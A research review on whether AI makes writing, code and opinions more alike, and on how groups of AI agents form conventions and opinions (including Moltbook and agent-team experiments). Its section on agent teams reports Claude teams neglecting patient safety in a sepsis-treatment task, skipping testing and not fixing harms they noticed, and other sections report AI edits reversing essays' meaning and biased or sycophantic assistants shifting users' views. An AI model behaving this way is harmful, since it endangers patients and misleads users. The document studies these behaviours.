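The best-known experiment comes from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and randomly allowed them no ideas from GPT-4, one idea, or up to five. Readers who did not know which writers had help rated stories from the group allowed up to five ideas 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful (suitable for the audience and publishable) than stories from the group allowed none.

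There is solid evidence that the stories written with access to AI were also more alike, but the effect was small. On a 0–100 scale, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.9 points higher when writers could get one AI idea, and 0.7 points higher when they could get up to five, than in the group without AI. The paper reports these differences as 10.7 and 8.9 percent, but those are percentages of the 8.1-point range of scores among writers without AI, so they don't mean the stories became 10.7 percent more alike.

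*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pools such experiments, found a larger average drop in diversity of 0.86 standard deviations, based on six comparisons from four studies. In experiments like the one with stories, everyone also gets ideas from the same model for the same task, while people at work bring their own facts and purposes.

Studies of published writing avoid that problem, but researchers cannot randomly assign who uses AI. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked how much the complexity of writing varied each month among Reddit stories, local news articles from the site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. More AI-written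 text predicted later drops in variation among the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but the relationship was not significant for the news articles.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers had three models polish Reddit posts and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the texts, while similarity scores suggested that the content had hardly changed. This is good evidence that AI makes writing styles more alike, but not much evidence about whether it makes ideas more alike.

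Evidence from scientific papers is mixed. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared each of 26,000 papers in eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the preceding five years, so that the growth of the literature would not create extra matches. The share of text that closely resembled recent work was about 0.4 percent until 2020 and 1.3 percent in 2025. The number of pairs of passages that made the same scientific point rose from about 26 a year to 139.

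Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found little sign of homogenization in the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Phrases shared across papers became more common from 2021, then returned to their historical level in 2026. Words typical of AI writing, such as "delve", peaked around 2024 and then became less common.

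In both studies the change began in 2021, before any author could have used ChatGPT. Simply comparing the years before and after its release would wrongly attribute the whole change to ChatGPT. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider it plausible that AI accelerated the change but do not claim to have found the cause. A change in style also need not reduce variety. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that abstracts now use longer words and are harder to read, but if every author's words lengthened equally, authors would still differ as much as before.

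### What 61,565 contest entries showed

Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because two programs can use the same method even if every name in them is different. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 submissions made from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction program for a given set of data.

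Burtch began with a trivial choice. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random steps so that other people can reproduce the results. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared, about 42 percent of submissions with a seed used 42 (a coincidence). By May 2026, 91.9 percent did. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month and then grew by about 1.2. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression that is the increase over the earlier trend.)

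To see whether the rest of the code had converged too, Burtch used two measures of how much the submissions to each contest differed. One counts short sequences of code and gives more weight to rare ones, so it reflects wording. The other uses an embedding model built for searching code, and reflects what a program does and how. To check the measures, Burtch made programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The wording measure grouped programs with the same naming style, and the embedding model grouped programs with the same method. Burtch removed comments and seeds before measuring, so the popularity of 42 as a seed could not affect the result.

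The wording of submissions has become more alike since ChatGPT. The average distance between submissions in wording had been steady at about 0.78, then began falling by 0.0017 a month, for a total drop of about 0.07 by May 2026. The effective rank of the wording also fell. Neither measure showed a significant trend in the submissions' approach.

The change in approaches was not statistically significant, but they may still have become more alike. For the average distance between approaches, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.0021 a month to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. The effective rank is stronger evidence against convergence, because its interval allows only a very slow decline. However, in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, submissions were more alike in approach as well as wording. The effect on approach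 was about half the size of the effect on wording, but statistically significant. The data are stronger evidence against a collapse in the variety of methods than against a slight narrowing.

The change in wording might have come from new contestants who let AI do everything. To check, Burtch took people who had competed before ChatGPT and compared each person's later work with their earlier work. Their wording also became more like their rivals', but their approaches did not.

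### People converge on what they delegate

The convergence was strongest in variable names and in the code for loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, which are central to a contest entry, did not become more alike. Burtch suggests that contestants tell the AI which algorithm to use but leave details such as the random seed and variable names to it, and these drift towards the AI's defaults.

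This explanation also fits the story experiment, where writers could get the idea itself from the AI and their stories became more alike. It is still a hypothesis, since Burtch saw the finished code but not what the contestants had asked the AI for. If it is right, convergence will spread from wording to methods as people hand AI larger tasks. Kaggle may also understate the problem, because contestants win by doing something their rivals haven't thought of, and someone writing a routine report has no such reason to be original.

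People may delegate more to AI than they realise. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviewed 19 participants. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. They felt fully in control because they could in principle edit everything.

People who produce similar work can all miss the same problems. Kaggle ranks contest entries on a public leaderboard using part of the test data, then determines the winners on a private leaderboard using the rest. In contests with more similar submissions, scores dropped further from the public to the private leaderboard. Burtch treats this as an association, since those contests may have differed in other ways.

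### Arguments and conclusions

Kim and colleagues had five leading AI models write essays on the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates. Of the human contributors' main arguments, 65.3 percent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' main arguments. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility, while one human contributor argued that peace comes from accepting the messiness of life.

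The human essays are a demanding comparison, because the newspaper invited the contributors and presumably wanted them to disagree. Ordinary readers might have repeated one another more. The study also used only one representative argument from each model per debate. When the researchers asked the models for varied essays, between 45 and 82 percent of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched none in the human essays.

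In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. Among the 27 who had it write much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher than among people without AI.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because access to AI was assigned at random but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let AI write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The 28 participants who used AI little or only for advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. A fair test would compare all 55 participants who could use AI with the 45 who could not, or assign heavy use at random.

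The second part of the study doesn't have this weakness. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021 and had three AI models revise them, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the AI revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, generally towards support for self-driving cars. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models could change an essay's meaning. One student had written that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks, and the AI changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

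The two sentences use nearly the same words, so an embedding might well score them as almost identical. This is a reason to doubt the reassuring similarity scores that Sourati and colleagues reported for polished texts. It also supports the finding of Tsirtsis and colleagues that AI edits shift the opinions expressed in social media posts.

### Are opinions becoming alike?

An essay's conclusion may not match its author's beliefs, though the two can change together. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what they wrote and what they later said they believed. This shows that a deliberately biased assistant can change people's opinions, but it doesn't show that ordinary use of AI makes opinions more alike.

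*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policies such as tax reform and emission targets, then had them discuss these policies in an ordinary conversation with one of six leading models. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel instead. People who discussed the policies changed their minds, but their views did not converge. The standard deviation of their views rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed the same, whereas in earlier studies it shrank when people discussed the same questions with one another.

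In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by contrast, an ordinary chat with AI moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 21.6 percent of a standard deviation. That experiment measured decisions and the other measured political attitudes, so both results may be right. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that ChatGPT has pushed political posts further apart, because AI tends to affirm what its users already think. Here too, posts written with AI may not reflect what the people posting them believe.

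There appear to be no published population-level data on whether AI has made people's opinions more alike. None of these studies, including the analysis of ChatGPT records behind the lock-in hypothesis and the small test on human forecasters, measures the opinions of a whole population over time. Long-running surveys could show whether opinions have become more or less varied since 2022, but not whether AI was responsible, since elections, wars and new social media platforms have also affected opinions in those years.

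### A study that could settle the matter

A decisive study would measure wording, ideas and opinions in the same people, and would assign AI at random to whole groups. In a study of 60 colleges with 100 students each, researchers could give 20 colleges one shared assistant, give another 20 several different assistants set up to offer varied suggestions, and have the last 20 wait a year for access. Variety is measured across a group, so the study would have 60 results to compare, not 6,000. Many students at the waiting colleges would use ChatGPT anyway, so the researchers would have to record everyone's use, and the study would measure the effect of adding AI to what students already use.

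All students would write about the same questions before the year began and again after it ended. Each time, they would write once with any tools they liked and once under supervision without AI. Supervision is essential, given what happened to the pilot by Schaeffer and colleagues. The unaided essays from the start of the year would show how alike students' answers were before the study gave anyone an assistant, which is the missing null model. Judges who did not know which college an essay came from would sort the essays by idea. The researchers would use an automatic measure only if it agreed with the judges. A confidential survey would record the spread of opinions as well as the average.

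The researchers could also test the delegation explanation by asking a random half of the students with assistants to choose their main argument before using the assistant. If Burtch is right, those students' arguments should stay varied even as their wording converges. If only the essays written with AI became more alike, the effect would probably end when people stopped using AI. If the supervised essays and survey answers also converged, especially in the colleges that shared one assistant, AI would be making the students themselves think more alike.

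## Do groups of AI agents behave as network models expect?

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents far more easily than a study of sixty colleges, so if network models work anywhere for AI, they should work here. These studies examine the agents themselves, which increasingly work in groups, rather than using them to represent people.

### Agents that settle on a name

Conventions, such as shaking hands, can arise among people without anyone deciding on them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether the same happens among language models. In each game, a program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions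 did not mention a wider group.

The groups still agreed on a letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. A simple mathematical model of this game, which researchers had already tested on people, predicted well how agreement developed.

The mathematical model gives every letter the same chance of winning, but groups of agents favoured some letters over others. When the only choices were Q and M, groups leaned towards M even though single agents showed no significant preference in their first game, so testing only those first choices would have missed the bias. The bias came from how agents reacted to their own history. Llama 3.1 agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45 percent of the time.

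The researchers then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent has been enough to overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2, and it also depended on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Groups of agents do have tipping points, as threshold models predict, but the threshold measured in people does not apply to them. The experiment also paired agents at random, so it could not show how the shape of a network affects the result.

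### Where a group's opinion ends up

Much of the apparent conflict between tests of the classical opinion models on groups of AI agents comes from the choice of topic. A language model has little preference between one letter and another, but it already leans one way on vaccines or gun control.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one of the best fits between a network model and the behavior of AI agents. Five copies of a language model discussed an invented man called Noah for 20 rounds, starting from opinions that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Software scored the tone of each message. The DeGroot model, in which each agent repeatedly averages its opinion with those of others, described the discussions among DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, but those among Mistral Large agents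 much less well.

The design made a good fit likely. None of the models had a prior opinion of Noah, and the instructions told agents to combine other people's messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average. He et al. also estimated the DeGroot model's 20 free weights from the same 95 opinion changes they used to judge the fit, so this was not an out-of-sample test.

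In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash for 80 rounds on networks of various shapes. They chose topics on which models have leanings, such as Bitcoin and veganism. The agents usually came to agree, but the DeGroot model did not predict which position they would reach. Its predictions of "for", "neutral" or "against" were right 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it.

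The same theory did predict how fast the agents would agree. It uses the network and the weight each agent gives its neighbours to calculate what share of the disagreement should remain after each round. If 90 percent remains, for example, disagreement takes between six and seven rounds to halve. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured closely matched these calculations.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* helps explain why the predictions got the speed of opinion change right but the final opinions wrong. Groups of 30 agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, and the study fitted several opinion models to some of the runs and used them to predict the others. Adding a pull on all the agents towards the same opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. Adding stubbornness or giving more weight to like-minded neighbours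 hardly helped. On several topics, a model that ignored the neighbours did as well as any other.

Such a pull toward a shared opinion acts like a fixed AI assistant that everyone consults. Even a weak pull eventually determines where the group ends up, because averaging alone does not favor any particular opinion. If every agent moves a quarter of the remaining distance to the shared opinion at each step, which is within the range the researchers estimated, the group covers 94 percent of the distance in ten steps. People who keep returning to their original views would stop partway, but the agents did not, even though their instructions kept reminding them of their starting opinions.

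A designer could supply the missing anchor by tying agents to their first opinions. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models distort opinions when they put them into words. For example, GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, while Llama shifted all opinions downwards. In groups that simply averaged opinions, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored groups stayed much closer to the right value.

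### Does the shape of the network matter?

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested eight small open models. Dhayalkar told each model that it had given a claim a certain probability, reported another agent's probability, and recorded the model's new answer. An agent that averages the two numbers would always answer between them. When the numbers were well apart, 5 to 24 percent of answers, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's number.

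Dhayalkar derived a rule for each model from these answers and used it to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. A network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. In groups of 12 live agents, changing the network's shape moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Simulated populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing popular falsehoods.

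This is compatible with the finding that the network predicts how fast agents agree, because Yazici and colleagues measured speed, while Dhayalkar measured which opinion the agents ended up with. Classical theory links connectivity only to speed. If all agents have equal influence, it predicts that any connected network will settle on the average of the starting opinions, whatever its shape. The theory is therefore consistent with connectivity failing to predict the final opinion, but not with the fact that, for most of the models, the starting opinions did not predict it well either. Dhayalkar's title claims too much, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

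Stubborn agents also had less influence in these simulations than in the naming game. When 10 percent of agents never changed their minds, they shifted the final average by at most 0.15 and mainly stopped the others from agreeing. One likely reason is that agents earned points for matching in the naming game but not in these simulations. Ten percent would also have been too few to overturn some of the conventions that Ashery and colleagues tested.

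### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

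Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 15,083 active accounts over the first twelve days and found that a few received almost all the attention. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient for upvotes was 0.992, which is what it would be if fewer than one account in a hundred had shared all the upvotes equally and the rest had received none. Posting was much more even, at 0.601. Half of the accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes.

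The agents also rarely reciprocated comments. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts only about 1 percent of the time. Li found nearly the same rate and gives 20 to 30 percent as typical of human social networks. Part of that gap may come from how researchers counted. Price and colleagues could see comments on posts but not replies to those comments, so they could not count an author's answer to a commenter as reciprocation. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, counted replies to comments and still found fewer mutual exchanges than in a null model that rewired the links at random while keeping each account's number of links the same.

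Theory suggests that Moltbook, like lopsided banking networks, would be most fragile if it lost its hubs. Positive sentiment fell by 43 percent in the first three days, according to research that Li cites. A change in who was posting could produce that fall without any agent influencing another, so the fall alone does not show contagion, though a modeller might conclude that bad moods were spreading from agent to agent.

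It is unclear who was posting on Moltbook, which is a serious problem for studies of it. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and journalists found that an unsecured database let people post as any agent. Price and colleagues make no claim about who was behind the accounts, and Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI.

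### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li tried to separate the two. The software that ran the agents woke them on a schedule, at least four hours apart, to read the forum and decide whether to post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score well above 1.

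Scores below 0.5 counted as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82 percent of all accounts had too few posts to classify.

However, regular timing is not the same as autonomy. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.7, which would exclude it from the autonomous group even though nobody had interfered. A person who sets a script to post an advertisement every hour would be included in the group. Accounts in the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about twice the six posts that a four-hour schedule allows, so many of them were probably not following the schedule the method relies on.

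Li checked the method using a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline on 31 January because of the security breach. When it returned on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. (Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are 68 hours apart.) Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction came back first, as expected if the classification were right.

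This check is weaker than it looks. The same paper reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9 percent in the three days after the restart, and explains that scheduled agents came back before humans did because they needed no reconnecting. The two accounts cannot both be true. The outage may also have created the irregular timing. An agent with ten four-hour gaps between posts and one 68-hour gap would score close to 2 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second. If the outage stayed in the data, accounts that were active before it and returned promptly would look irregular no matter who ran them.

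Li also traced six viral themes to the first post on each and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This could easily be chance, because only four of the six originators could be classified by timing, and four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. After the restart, hostility to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of posts, which Li takes as a sign that people had been keeping it going. But references to "my human", a phrase that Moltbook's instructions suggested to agents, also fell by about three-quarters.

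The percentages are therefore rough, but other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, which suggests a coordinated script. The four accounts then almost stopped commenting. On a network map they would have looked like the most active members of an AI society, and a modeller might have simulated what would happen if they failed.

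The researchers may have counted Moltbook's comments and upvotes accurately, but the counts are evidence about AI agents only to the extent that agents decided what to write. The 1 percent reciprocity rate may reflect spam, which would make it a poor basis for predicting how rumours would spread among, say, companies' purchasing agents.

### Teams with a shared goal

Experiments on agent teams avoid this problem because the researchers control every member. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same Claude model, one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.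 Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between them.

The teams gave safety less weight than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour on one task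 from the single agent's behaviour or from the same team's behaviour on the other task.

The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, though the connection was much weaker for the news recommender.

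Adding links between agents did not consistently fix the problem. A group chat for all nine agents helped in some cases, but having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety document before dividing up the work and one coder took responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. A diagram of who can message whom would not show which agent has that responsibility.

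### One agent for each user

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that serves all users, across 77 scenarios in which the users compete for something scarce. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could message one another and 7 percent if they could not.

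Larger teams were often less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A model that assumes each added agent contributes as much as the last would greatly overestimate how much the larger teams do.

Direct messaging did not always help. In a fully booked clinic where agents sought urgent appointments for patients, Opus 5 teams had an 81 percent success rate without direct messages and 70 percent with them. The teams without messaging could still read shared notes about the patients.

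In a third setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of cases, so a network map would have shown a working link almost every time. But the request reached that agent's working context in time for the order in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73 percent of reruns, compared with 46 percent without the block.

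The remedies differed by setting. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order worked no better than rerunning the case, but the smaller computing teams outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, stricter instructions on booking and following up raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, also above the coordinator. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a coordinator, but someone has to identify the problem in each setting, and when the agents belong to strangers, there may be no one with the authority to impose a fix.

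Agents can also interfere with each other because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and chose which option to request. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. Gemini groups completed an average of 5.0 jobs, compared with 5.5 when all nine agents also received the same number in their instructions and 7.25 when each received a different number. The overall share of requests for each option hardly changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices. One model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received. These collisions resemble a correlated failure more than a cascade.
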